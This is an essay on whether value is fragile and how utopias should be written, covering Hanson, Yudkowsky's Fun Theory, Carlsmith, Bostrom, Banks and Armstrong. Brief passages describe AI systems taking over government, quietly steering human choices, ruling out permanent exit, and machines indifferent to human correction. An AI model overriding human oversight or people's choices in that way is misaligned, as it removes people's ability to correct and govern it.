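Robin Hanson thinks that Yudkowsky's argument proves far too much. Hanson's review of the new book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), summarises part of its case. We can predict little about what a mind will want later from how it was trained, and joyful or valuable states of mind are rare, so a future run by such minds will contain little value. Hanson replies that evolution and culture will change our own descendants too, so if the reasoning were sound, we should expect them to be joyless as well, and to kill anyone weaker than themselves.

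Some people replied to Hanson that machines may change much faster than people, or that human desires are less pliable. He doesn't see why speed in clock time should matter, and he thinks culture already makes people quite pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare, that training predicts nothing, and that all influence over future minds has to happen at the start. People might have a long period to watch how the new minds behaved and reward the good ones.

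Readers of Hanson's piece argued over how predictable such changes are. One of the book's examples is that nobody could have foreseen from natural selection that humans would like ice cream. Falk Lieder thought this was predictable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things like sugar and fat, and these also respond to good imitations. Erich Grunewald answered that this explanation works for ice cream but hardly for poetry, comedy or monasticism. Comedy supports the claim that values drift unpredictably, but it also made life better.

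Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* records a debate in which a speaker called Katja gives Hanson a better answer. She wouldn't mind if she stopped enjoying broccoli and came to enjoy something else, as long as she kept the underlying value of having food she likes. When Hanson asks for an example of a change that worries her, she suggests machines that want only profit, and he points out that people already want profit. But people who want profit usually want other things as well, and the worry is about minds that want nothing else.

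Hanson's objection is strong against the broadest form of the thesis, because if every small change destroyed nearly all value, the changes of the last few centuries should have done so several times over. It is weaker against the claim about missing values, because descending from us would not make a civilisation without consciousness any better.

Yudkowsky's account of boredom is meant to answer a related hope, that evolution or competition would bring back something like human values if they disappeared. Competition may well favour curiosity, since a civilisation that stopped looking for better methods would lose to one that kept looking. But it favours only as much curiosity as helps a civilisation compete, and only about subjects that help it do so. A civilisation could keep inventing better ways to mine and never produce a song. Hanson's most confident prediction in the debate was that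 our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. This is probably true, but they could be adapted to their circumstances without enjoying them.

*Fragility of Value vs LLMs* gives a different reason to think that slightly wrong values could be good enough. A machine that wants to do whatever humans want has a motive to find out what that is, so it will correct a passable first guess. That guess must be close enough that the machine does no irreparable damage while it learns, and the machine must already care about things like honesty and being willing to shut down. If it forgot music, people would tell it, and it could correct the mistake as long as it cared what they said. The machine that sent Stephen to Mars couldn't recover because it didn't care what people told it.

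### Human beings as one another's paperclippers

The argument from extremal Goodhart applies to any two sets of values that differ slightly, not just to those of humans and machines. Human beings' values also differ slightly from one another. Carlsmith therefore asks why, if the argument is right, each of us shouldn't regard everyone else as a sort of paperclip maximiser.

He borrows an illustration from Scott Alexander. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by moral rules all agree that it is good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor. But if each side pushed its principle to the limit, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, the believers would sing hymns forever in enormous cubes of semi-precious stone, and the rule-followers would all have to become libertarians. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative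 utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, usually agree, but the ideal universe is full of bliss for the first group and empty for the second. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about exactly which kind of pleasure is best. Egoists disagree from the start, because each wants good things for themselves.

People also differ from their own past selves. Reading a moving book or falling in love slightly changes a person's values, and by this reasoning her earlier self should be horrified. Carlsmith jokingly concludes that the only safe ruler of the universe is oneself at this precise moment, though he thinks the premises do lead in that direction.

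One reply is that people would agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another reply is that humans resemble each other far more than they resemble machines. Carlsmith accepts in the 2025 essay that this is a real difference, but it doesn't establish how much resemblance is enough. He suggests that if the theory's predictions about humans are implausible, we should ask what is special about machines, and that if the predictions are alarming, we should be alarmed about humans too.

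He himself thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than paperclips. He also thinks much of the horror comes from imagining a single all-powerful agent that rearranges every galaxy to suit itself. People have always lived among others whose values differ from theirs, and they use laws, bargains and checks on power so that they never have to find out what their neighbours would do as dictators. But he points out that sharing power isn't enough if everyone who shares it is indifferent to you, as they would be if a paperclip maximiser and a drawing-pin maximiser divided the world between them.

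A reader of the 2024 essay noticed that if it is bad for me whenever the world gains powerful beings who don't share my exact values, then ordinary population growth is bad for me too, and I should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. Hardly anyone believes this, because other people also write books, cure diseases and make good company. That is a sensible reason to reject the broadest version of the fragility claim, at least while nobody can optimise the universe alone.

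The same reasoning applies to utopias. If a slight difference in values were enough to make a society worthless to someone, readers should find nearly every other person's ideal society worthless, and Karnofsky's respondents didn't. But most utopias don't take anyone's values to an extreme. When an author does take one ideal to an extreme, as Huxley did with contentment, the result is much closer to what the theory predicts.

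### Futures that would be good enough

Many people will feel that this discussion sets too high a standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who thinks the future is about as good as it needs to be if people are rich, free and able to live as they like, whatever they choose to do. They reply with their list of flaws that contented people might not notice. But the person they describe could accept every item on the list and still say that a world can be very good while falling well short of the best. Their scale wouldn't show this, because it measures every future against extinction and the best humanity could reach.

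They don't claim that humanity is bound to fail, either. A small island is easy to reach with good navigation, and people who care about getting the future right may steer towards a good one. Later in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) asks whether most people will aim at the good at all.

Yudkowsky accepts more variety than his thesis suggests. If things go right, he expects a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like him, pursue pleasures he can't imagine and live lives he could never understand. His conditions are that there be conscious beings with enjoyable experiences, that the experiences not repeat for ever, that they connect to something outside the beings' own heads, and that the beings learn, discover and choose freely. A vast number of very different worlds would meet these conditions, but he thinks failing even one of the most important can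 leave a world with almost no value.

People who call value fragile and people who say that many futures would be good enough may therefore disagree less than they think. They could agree that countless worlds are good and that there are a few things whose absence would ruin any of them. They would still have to settle what those things are. For most of the goods that readers miss in utopias, such as adventure, privacy or quarrels, nobody has shown that losing just one would leave a world with almost no value.

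## Proposals for what a good world must contain

In the weeks before *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky published a series of essays about what a future must contain for people to want to live in it. He called the subject Fun Theory, and in *Fun Theory* he introduces it as "a concrete theory of transhuman values", meaning values for people whom technology has taken beyond present human limits. He then condensed the essays into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of rules for novelists and anyone else trying to imagine a better world.

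As a theory of value, Fun Theory is closest to an objective list. According to LessWrong's reference page, also called *Fun Theory*, a fulfilled life needs love, learning, challenge and pleasure, among other things, and people who design futures often maximise just one of these. In his laws, Yudkowsky also covers how goods should be arranged over a lifetime, and he warns writers against activities that people only feel they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns in Heaven, which believers can't admit would be dull. In this respect his view is closer to a hybrid theory, since enjoyment matters too.

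His first law is that authors should imagine a typical day for someone who has been living in the utopia for a while. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he will never have to work again, but two months later he might not be having much fun.

### The laws of fun

Most of the other laws concern challenge and novelty, control over one's own life, ties to other people, improvement over time, or limits on pain.

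In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people value the process of reaching a goal as well as the result, so a better world would replace drudgery with more interesting difficulties. He considers the common prediction that machines will do all the work and wonderful computer games will keep everyone from being bored. Games take effort too, and programmers could remove it with software that takes over whenever a player gets stuck. If they kept removing effort, players would end up staring forever at a screen showing "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky's view rules out paradises of rest like the medieval Land of Cockaigne, where there is plenty to eat and nobody works.

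Players of online games partly support his view. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* (2018) complains that *World of Warcraft* lost something valuable when it removed the work from such games. But one reader of *High Challenge*, who had played *World of Warcraft* for more than 1,000 hours despite being rich and fit enough for almost any other pastime, gave a less flattering explanation of its appeal. The reader said the goals were clear and small rewards came so steadily that playing felt like having a wire in the brain's pleasure centre. Some of the apparent appeal of challenge may therefore come from frequent rewards.

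Novelty matters because people get bored once they have learned what an activity can teach them. Yudkowsky would therefore like people to become more intelligent over time, which would open up challenges they can't yet understand. But this shouldn't happen too quickly, because more intelligent people also get bored sooner.

Yudkowsky's laws about control are directed against worlds where kindly superior beings arrange everyone's life. He thinks people should plan their own futures, and he would rather have a world with the same good, stable rules for everyone than one where somebody keeps adjusting individual lives. He is also suspicious of extra options, because if a climber could call for a lift to the summit at any moment, the climb might feel less real even if she never called. This is a problem for Nozick's and Karnofsky's schemes, which assume that an exit does no harm to people who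 don't use it.

Yudkowsky thinks dealing with other minds makes life richer, so his laws about ties to other people rule out artificial partners and anything else that makes people need each other less. They also count against a society in which everyone competes with everyone else. Yudkowsky points out that our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where people had some influence over the band's politics and a fair chance of being the best at something, whereas few people can be the best of six billion. His own earlier utopia, where great scientists are as famous as rock stars, fits badly with the law against such competition.

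A world that is perfect from the first day breaks Yudkowsky's laws about improvement. He wants each person's life to keep getting better, in pleasantly surprising ways. He also wants events to have lasting consequences, since a series of excellent but unconnected video games doesn't make a life story.

On pain, Yudkowsky suggests that penalties should be in proportion to mistakes. Touching a hot stove might cause a nasty blister, but looking away for two seconds would never put anyone in a wheelchair for life. This excludes worlds that keep every present misery because misery builds character. Religious writers have defended the real world on such grounds, and the *Fun Theory* page replies that even a designer who cared mainly about freedom and self-reliance would have made something better. His proposal doesn't exclude a world without any pain, though Yudkowsky claims that fiction can't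 be set there.

Yudkowsky leaves satisfying all these requirements at once "as an exercise to the reader". This is hard because the laws conflict. For example, people who make everything for themselves need each other less, and people who are free to plan their own lives may remove the surprises from them. He adds that the list is incomplete, since he never got round to humour. An author can use the list to find faults in a proposed world, but nobody has shown that any world would satisfy all of it.

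### One person's taste

In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) reviewed the laws as someone who might have to live under them. She responded to the law about not knowing what improvements lie ahead with only a scream. She also didn't see why life should keep getting better when people could jump straight to a wonderful level and stay there. She argued that if they got bored, the level wasn't really staying the same.

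Alicorn thought other laws of Yudkowsky's confused fun with self-sufficiency. He had praised hunter-gatherers for whittling their own flutes, but she replied that they also listened to music other people played and carried things in baskets other people wove. She might want to play the flute now and wait until her seventeenth century of life to learn to whittle one. If a machine could easily solve a problem for her but refused for the sake of her personal growth, she would resent it as she had resented pointless school exercises.

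Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Alicorn had mistaken the purpose of the list. One explained that the laws were meant to train readers to notice flaws in proposed utopias, not as rules for a machine to enforce. Another said the law about surroundings requires only something more like the savannah than a windowless office, so Alicorn could have the pleasant park she wanted. A friend of Alicorn's also had some sympathy with the law about living by one's own strength. She said that for many people she knew, the worst thing in their lives was knowing that they weren't good at much.

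The reply about enforcement is correct, but it doesn't defend the laws as a theory of value. Alicorn thinks the law about surprises would make her miserable, and she says she has never yet overestimated how much people differ. If she would flourish without surprises, then a good life doesn't have to contain them. Her complaint is the same as the one about uniform utopias, applied to a list that was supposed to prevent them. One of her commenters noticed that no utopian author had ever included videos of kittens, though he guessed that people in a real utopia would want to spend hundreds of hours watching them.

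### Removing boredom and pain from people

Nearly all the laws assume that people keep roughly the feelings they have now. *Utopic Nightmares* (2021), an essay on LessWrong, argues that people needn't. Boredom evolved because it was useful, and it helped drive scientific progress. Once further progress would do little to improve people's lives, they could remove boredom from their minds or choose when to feel it. The essay compares this to the way people already avoid company that makes them angry or unhappy. If complete control over their feelings made life too predictable to be exciting, people could edit that reaction too.

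The essay then applies this reasoning to children. If one set of genes is best, it seems unfair to give any child a worse one, and the same goes for upbringing. Everyone would then have the same body and personality. The author was horrified when this first occurred to him, during an argument about *Brave New World*, but suspected that he was reacting as a visitor from the past would react to the present.

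Readers disputed the assumption that there is a single best kind of person. They argued that some differences are harmless, that people may be happier with friends who aren't copies of themselves, and that one disease might wipe out a population of identical people. The author conceded that the conclusion about identical people would fail if several kinds of people turned out to be equally good, but this does not affect the proposal about boredom.

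Whether removing boredom would work depends on what is wrong with a repetitive life. If the only problem is that repetition feels tedious, removing that feeling solves it. But if such a life also lacks something worth having, boredom is how people notice the lack, and removing it is like treating appendicitis with painkillers. Yudkowsky takes the second view, since he thinks losing boredom could by itself ruin a future. One of the essay's readers went further and said he would rather die than take a drug that gave him the thrill of discovery with nothing to discover. The author could fairly reply that this reader was judging such a life without the mental changes that would come with it.

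Yudkowsky does not object in principle to altering minds. In *Changing Emotions* (2009) he looks forward to emotions that nobody has yet felt, but he thinks people badly underestimate the difficulty. His example is a man who says he would like to be a woman for a week. Giving him a female body would require remapping the parts of his brain that control movement, and he would still have a male mind, wearing the body "like a suit of clothing". Replacing his brain with a typical woman's would, in Yudkowsky's view, replace him with someone else. To become a woman and still understand his own memories, he would need a brain that could work in both male and female ways, and no human being has ever had one.

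A reader who had transitioned from male to female objected that Yudkowsky had little evidence for assuming that biology fixes gendered behaviour. Others thought that most people who make this wish just want a different body and would let their brains adapt. The example may be a poor one, but his main worry doesn't depend on it. He warns, "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." Sledge was content after the humanoids operated on him. People who had edited out their boredom would presumably be content too, so their contentment couldn't show that they had chosen well.

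Yudkowsky ends by asking what distinguishes good emotional changes from bad ones, but doesn't answer. The *Fun Theory* page proposes that people give up whatever they would, on reflection, rather be without, such as bloodlust, and keep the rest. By that standard, boredom should probably be reduced but not eliminated. Hardly anyone would miss being bored in a queue, but many would still want to tire of a film by the hundredth viewing.

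The best-known case for a much larger change comes from the British philosopher David Pearce, who argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. Under his proposal, people would still feel better at some times than at others, but their worst moments would be better than the best moments people have now. A drop from ecstasy to delight could then warn them that something was wrong, as pain does.

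Pearce's proposal answers the objection that people without pain would keep injuring themselves, and it leaves them reasons to prefer one thing to another. It's less clear that it leaves room for grief. A widow in Pearce's world would be less happy than she was before her husband died, but still happier than anyone at a wedding today. Pearce could say that what matters in grief is how much she valued her husband, and that her loss of happiness shows this well enough. Someone who thinks a death ought to hurt won't accept that. But if they want to keep suffering in the world for the sake of grief, they also have to explain why it should include suffering that has nothing to do with love, such as cluster headaches.

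Yudkowsky's law that people should change their surroundings before their minds is good advice when either change would work. But some unhappiness has little to do with surroundings. Improving a city will not cure a severe depression that comes from the brain, for example. Refusing to change minds in such cases avoids the risk of changing them but leaves people with a known harm.

### Purpose when nobody's effort is needed

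Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) opens by asking what a greyhound would do if it caught the mechanical lure it chases. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who helped devise the reversal test, supposes that humanity develops superintelligent machines safely and governs them well. Work disappears first, which he considers a fairly shallow problem because people could learn to live for hobbies, conversation, art and sport. According to Matthew Hammerton's review (2024), most of the book is about the deeper problem of what happens when people's efforts on their own behalf become pointless too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their muscles while they slept, or to study if a machine could write the knowledge into their brain.

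Bostrom calls this condition *post-instrumental*, since human effort is no longer a means to anything. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares the need to earn a living and brush one's teeth to an insect's exoskeleton: it holds a human life together as the exoskeleton holds the insect's soft parts together. He wonders whether people without such needs would turn into contented blobs. They could also change their own natures at will, so they couldn't count on their characters to give their lives structure.

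Bostrom answers by adding one good at a time. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too readily because they haven't tried the kinds that would be available. Next he adds something to take pleasure in, such as beauty or understanding something true. He then adds activities that are worth doing for their own sake. Some of these goods would run out. A reader might get everything she could from Shakespeare in a few decades. But Yudkowsky's law of novelty doesn't account for pleasures that may survive repetition. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom suggests that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

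None of this gives anyone a purpose, so Bostrom adds what he calls *artificial purpose*. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but only if she gets it there with a club. People in a post-instrumental world could likewise adopt goals that rule out asking a machine for help. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits had already imagined a utopia where people do nothing but play games. John Danaher, writing for the technology think tank IEET, defends such a life using Thomas Hurka's argument that achieving something difficult can be good even when the goal is trivial.

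Christopher Yorke objects that nobody has said what these utopian games would be like. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), he argues that Suits thought people should start inventing them now, which they can hardly do without some idea of what to invent. This is a lot to ask, since no one in the year 1000 could have described chess boxing or *Tetris*, and both turned out to be possible. Scott Alexander has a more specific doubt in his Astral Codex Ten review. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could tell two weightlifters in advance how much each would lift. And if athletes could buy new bodies, the richest would win. The example of chess is only partly reassuring. People still play and watch it although any phone can beat the world champion, but two human players don't know which of them will win, and Alexander expects that uncertainty to disappear.

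Some purposes might survive without anybody inventing them, and Bostrom thinks relationships are among the most likely. Bi's interview with Nick Bostrom (2025) discusses a robot that is better than a child's parent at everything, from changing nappies to giving comfort. Bostrom thinks something would be lost if the robot replaced the parent, even if the child couldn't tell the difference, because the relationship with that particular parent would have ended. The Independent gives the example of a present that someone makes by hand to express a feeling for the recipient. A machine couldn't make it instead, because the point is that the giver made it. Religious observance is similar, since a robot can't fast on a believer's behalf. And if a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can do it.

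These purposes are more secure than golf, but they depend on what other people want. A mother has a purpose as long as her son wants to hear from her rather than from a perfect imitation. In a world where people can edit their own desires, he could easily remove that one. Bostrom also considers a deliberate version, in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to help. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky", which seems right, because the climber would do more good by persuading her friend to cancel the arrangement.

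Some people would still feel that their lives had no meaning. Hammerton explains that on a leading theory, by Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces some, which people can't do if all their efforts are redundant. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in such a world could do better than anyone can now. Hammerton objects that Bostrom develops a theory of meaning on which this would be enough, but doesn't defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning, but the book doesn't give readers a way to weigh them against meaning.

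Hanson raises a different objection in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. He argues that the book describes what would satisfy people much like Bostrom, whom he classes with left-wing academics in rich Western countries. It has little to offer someone who wants honour, victory over enemies or a vast number of descendants. Hanson also expects values to change so much that nobody with Bostrom's tastes will be around to enjoy the result. Bostrom could accept this prediction without giving up anything he says about value. The first point is harder to dismiss. A man who wants to conquer his neighbours can do it in a game, but a good world cannot satisfy him if he wants to conquer them in reality.

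Alexander's favourite idea in Bostrom's book, mentioned there only in passing, is to have zones where utopia is suspended. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die, because no machine would come to save her. Such zones would restore real stakes for anyone who wanted them, but people would have to decide what to do if she shouted from the crevasse that she had changed her mind. Alexander thinks they might need to settle such questions through politics, which could itself be a source of purpose that Bostrom neglects.

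### Concrete and sublime utopias

Carlsmith suspects that most such pictures are far too modest. On his blog, Hands and Cities, he divides visions of utopia into *concrete* ones, which describe specific, human-scale things, and *sublime* ones, which stress how far the future would exceed our understanding. One friend's concrete utopia is sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Most literary utopias are also concrete, since they show recognisable people under somewhat different political and sexual arrangements.

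Carlsmith objects that these places are too small, however attractive they sound. (He thinks Omelas without the child sounds quite nice.) He borrows an example from Bostrom, who imagines great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes would have overlooked nearly everything else about being human. Writers who describe a tidier version of their own society may be making the same mistake, particularly if people will one day have much more powerful minds.

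Sublime utopias avoid the mistake but tend to lose their appeal. "Eternal union with God in perfect love" can't put off people who dislike hymns, but it doesn't give them much to look forward to. Carlsmith notices the same problem in descriptions of Hell, since separation from God is much less frightening than torture.

Carlsmith's remedy is to start from the best moments of people's actual lives. In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008), a future being urges the reader to remember such a moment and treat it as evidence that a higher kind of life is possible. Carlsmith agrees that the best experience anyone has had proves life can be at least that good. He thinks it can almost certainly be far better, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts and its signals travel at most a few hundred metres per second, both far below what physics allows. If small changes in brain chemistry can turn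 misery into joy, much larger changes should produce states that no one has yet felt.

The argument shows that better experiences are probably possible, but not that people would value them in proportion. Carlsmith recognizes this, and says that if he is wrong, it will most likely be because human values are small. Another gap is that many people's best moments, such as the birth of a child or the end of a long struggle, were good partly because of what was happening. Making the feeling a thousand times stronger wouldn't make those events correspondingly more significant.

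Bostrom's letter is also of little use for Yudkowsky's test of the typical day, because it doesn't describe how its writer spends an ordinary day. Carlsmith doesn't mind this lack of detail, because he thinks people now should protect the chance of building a utopia and leave the details to wiser descendants. That may be the right policy for a civilisation, but it leaves a novelist without material.

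## Attempts to write a successful utopia

A story about a successful utopia needs a struggle that doesn't make the utopia a bad place to live. Writers have found one in foreign wars, the society's own faults, invasion, challenges that people set themselves, and the confusion of newcomers. Whichever they choose, they tend to leave out much of ordinary life in the utopia.

### The Culture and its neighbours

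The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set most of his science fiction in and around the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people and many intelligent machines. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a society with no money or laws. If someone commits murder, others offer treatment and assign a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the murderer for life to prevent a second killing. People can release drugs from glands in their own bodies, switch off pain and change sex over about a year. Most die after 350 to 400 years, though anyone can choose immortality. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery. Artificial intelligences called Minds, far cleverer than any human, run the spaceships and most of the habitats.

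Banks told Jude Roberts (2014) that he invented the Culture to solve a problem in *Use of Weapons*. He wanted his hero, a brilliant soldier named Zakalwe, to be on the right side, so he needed a society with good intentions that would hire such people for its dirty work. Most of the novels follow outsiders, or agents of Contact, the small organisation that deals with other civilisations and interferes in some of them. *Consider Phlebas* (1987) is about a man fighting for the Culture's enemies. *The Player of Games* (1988) starts inside the Culture with a bored champion, then sends him to compete in a cruel empire. The science-fiction website io9 pointed out to Banks that his characters were often disenchanted with the Culture or had defected from it.

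This makes for good plots but gives little evidence about how the other trillions live. Banks wrote in his essay that Contact "no more typifies its host than an armed service does a peaceful state". He thought people from our time would find daily life there either very peaceful or rather disappointing, depending on their temperament. Technology changes so slowly that an aircraft may be handed down through several generations. *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008) reports that when CNN asked Banks that question, he called the Culture his "secular heaven", but added that he hadn't surveyed humanity to find out what everyone else's utopia would be.

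### Yudkowsky's extra lion

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky calls Banks "the one to beat" but argues that life in the Culture is too easy and too predictable by the standards of Fun Theory. The Culture's games are very complicated but have no lasting consequences, and its citizens don't seem to get any cleverer over four centuries.

Yudkowsky's main complaint about the Culture is its Minds, which he compares to the lion Aslan in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help Aslan to defeat the White Witch, but he musters the army and beats her himself, so the children hardly matter. The plot would make more sense without him. Yudkowsky thinks the Minds make the Culture's people unimportant in the same way. He asks readers to imagine having the Culture's wealth, health and freedom with no Minds above them, and expects them to prefer that. He would let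 existing people grow into Minds gradually, and then decide for themselves what new beings to create. If there must be Minds from the start, he thinks they should keep out of ordinary people's affairs, or people should have different emotions, so that they don't care about being outclassed.

Banks had conceded much of this. His essay says that the Culture's humans would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty, and need Contact's good works to feel "vicariously useful". On the starships their status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He told Roberts that people in the Culture make art only as amateurs, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. He also compared the Culture at its worst to the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread to the villagers, although the Culture, unlike the lady's family, did nothing to make the people it helps poor.

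Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's good works can't justify its citizens' way of life. If that life is good, it needs no further justification, and if it isn't, the Culture will eventually run out of people to save. He overlooks the possibility that helping others is part of what makes a life good. But that would justify only the lives of citizens who help, and hardly any citizens work for Contact.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought the humans did have a role. One argued that earlier human civilisations had collapsed because people sought military glory, and that the Minds protect everyone from would-be conquerors, but this only explains why humans need Minds, which Yudkowsky hadn't denied. The same reader pointed out that a few of the thirty trillion humans in the novels reliably make the right decision, and that the Minds respect them for it. He also appealed to the economics of trade, in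 which a country that is better at making everything still gains by buying from a less productive one. Somebody replied that this fails if the Minds could use the matter in a human body to make another Mind.

A better objection is to Yudkowsky's alternative, in which people can grow into Minds at whatever pace suits them. Somebody will want to grow extremely fast, and everyone else will then live with a former neighbour who far surpasses them. Yudkowsky could limit how fast anyone may grow, but the objector found it odd to hold one person back because others weren't ready for someone so clever.

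Banks gave another answer in a 2011 interview, *In conversation with David Conyers*, where he said that the humans give the Minds a reason to live and something to do. On this account, the Minds need people roughly as grandparents need grandchildren. That would satisfy anyone who wants to matter to somebody, but not a surgeon who wants to matter because she is good at surgery.

### A poor moon and a doomed island

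Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, subtitled *An Ambiguous Utopia*, is set partly on Anarres, a barren moon where anarchists settled about 170 years earlier. Their society has no government, prisons or private property, and a central office suggests jobs that anyone may refuse. The hero, a physicist called Shevek, gradually discovers that power has come back informally. A jealous senior colleague obstructs his work, and people fear their neighbours' opinion as they once feared the law. During a long drought, he and his partner feel bound to accept work that keeps them apart for four years. He visits the rich planet his ancestors left, is appalled by how it treats its poor, and returns home without knowing what welcome he will get.

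Le Guin shows many of Anarres's faults openly, so readers don't have to search for a hidden catch. Its most sympathetic citizens are the ones who want to change it, and Dahrendorf found such people missing from utopias. But readers can admire Anarres without wanting to move to a desert where they might go hungry. Le Guin never shows the society with plenty to eat, so readers can't tell whether its solidarity depends on hardship.

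In *Island* (1962), Huxley described at length the kind of sane community he wished he had offered John the Savage. The people of Pala, an island in South-East Asia, combine Buddhism with Western science. Every child belongs to a club of about twenty families and can stay with another household when life with her parents becomes difficult. Will Farnaby, a cynical journalist who secretly works for an oil magnate, is shipwrecked there, and the islanders spend most of the book explaining their customs to him. A neighbouring dictator invades Pala in the last pages.

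The invasion shows that Pala is weak, but not that life there is bad. The ending is poignant in a way the conversations aren't, and it spares Huxley from showing how Pala would cope with another century of peace. *Island* also shares several features with *Brave New World*, including a drug, universal contraception and the deliberate conditioning of children. But people take the drug for insight in Pala and for escape in the World State, so a reader can't judge either society from a list of its institutions.

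### Armstrong's harder rules

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has written two stories set in good worlds. In "Just another day in utopia", a woman called Ishtar goes to sleep beside her lover and wakes up locked in a safe on a falling aeroplane, at the start of one of the adventures that fill her life. For the later story he set himself stricter rules. He ruled out a fake utopia with a secret for the hero to uncover, an imperfect one with problems left to solve, and an outside enemy, which he recognised as Banks's solution. The characters also had to be real people doing what they wanted, so the world had to include internet trolls and fanatics and still be a great place for everyone.

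He wanted to keep whatever was good in bad things. For example, a repressive theocracy might offer a sense of place that liberal democracies lack, and a better world could supply it without the repression. He borrowed ideas from Yudkowsky's essays on fun, from Alexander's archipelago and from live role-playing games.

*The Adventure* (Armstrong, 2020) begins with an old man called Grant dying alone and in pain while a message from his daughter arrives on his phone. He wakes up young in an old-fashioned classroom, where a woman hands him a butterfly net and tells him to catch some escaped goblins. While chasing them through a museum, he reads that artificial intelligences took over government in 2063 and founded a state called the Adventure. The woman is his granddaughter, who named herself "Of course I still love you" after a spaceship in one of Banks's novels. She arranged the chase so that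 he would enjoy being alive before he had time to worry about it.

Grant soon tires of her lessons and demands full control of his own mind. He starts with a sensible change, making himself more cautious. The more cautious he becomes, the more dangers he notices, so he keeps adding a little more caution. When she next visits, he is shivering inside a robot suit at the centre of a fortress hundreds of kilometres long. She restores his old personality without asking him. He is furious, but admits that she was right.

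After that, the plot consists mostly of things Grant decides to do. He builds a cemetery for everyone he has lost. He spends ten years studying sandworms so that he and two companions can run across a desert and earn citizenship of the Eternal City, a version of Rome. There he campaigns for nine years for humanity to explore the outer solar system before distant stars, and makes a speech that starts a traditional riot in which nobody can die. He eventually becomes the first man to walk on the dwarf planet Eris.

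Grant grows from an ordinary man into something close to a superintelligence, and what he does affects all of humanity, which addresses two of Yudkowsky's complaints about the Culture. Machines called the Powers still rank above him, but they mostly stay in the background and occasionally send orders that people may ignore. Even so, they arrange matters so that humans will probably make good choices, and a reader who dislikes Aslan may dislike the Powers almost as much, even though they are less visible.

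The fanatics are the hardest part of Armstrong's task. In *The Adventure*, people can run several copies of themselves and lead separate lives at once. Some live in strict medieval religious communities, where a celibate priest may have another copy working as a prostitute in a palace of pleasure. He can deny himself sincerely because he isn't missing anything. But a believer who thinks prostitution is a sin wants people not to do it, especially himself, and would be horrified by this arrangement. Armstrong's world lets him feel devout while defeating the purpose of his devotion. The troll is easier to accommodate. A woman in peacock feathers tells Grant outrageous lies at a party, but the Powers quietly make sure everyone knows the truth about anything important, so her lies are harmless and rather funny.

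Armstrong's answer to people who want to be permanently free of the Powers is less satisfying. In a second strand, a newly created mind called Boon works out for itself how the world is run. It concludes that letting anyone leave for good would be a mistake, since nobody could intervene if the leavers did something terrible. It then meets another mind that wants more independence for humans. This is the most serious political dispute in the story, but it takes up only a few lines. The two minds settle it at once by blending their values, with 37 per cent from Boon, 56 per cent from the other mind and 7 per cent from the average view. The reader never learns what this means for somebody who wants to leave.

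Armstrong admitted that he had packed in so many ideas that he told readers about the world more than he showed it. Readers mostly liked the story anyway. On LessWrong it received 101 points and 37 comments, and a curator called it rich and vivid and asked for many more like it. On another forum, the only comment came from someone who had been rereading it for years because it described a utopia they might want to live in better than nearly any other story did. A success story should achieve this, but the comment is only one reader's view. Another writer on LessWrong thought such detailed stories were a mistake. This writer argued that if future technology can edit what people find rewarding, it could give them perfect bliss directly, and variety and independence would serve no purpose. By that standard, Grant should have stayed on his happiness pill.

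### Newcomers and gradual change

Grant's first few hours are the liveliest part of Armstrong's story, and other writers have also made use of a newcomer's arrival. *Utopia, LOL* (Strange Horizons, 2017) is a comedy about Charlie, just out of cryogenic storage, and Kit, his guide to the future, whose attention span is about eleven seconds. She turns him into a bird without warning. He prefers a world modelled on *The Lord of the Rings* and lives among elves for ten years, but comes back disappointed, because he had wanted to fight orcs and save the world and the elves "just sat around being perfect". He then says he would like to be useful to somebody. The machine in charge has been waiting for this, since its makers forbade it to leave the solar system and it needs a human to explore the nearby stars. The joke about the elves is a fair criticism of older utopias, but in this story too, Charlie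 finds something worth doing only outside the good world.

Alexander Wales's web novel *Worth the Candle* is about 1.5 million words long. Its hero, a teenager from Kansas, is trapped in a world that resembles the games he used to run for his friends. He eventually gains the powers of a god, and the epilogue describes what he does with them. With Wales's permission, another writer adapted the epilogue for people who hadn't read the novel, changing some of the details.

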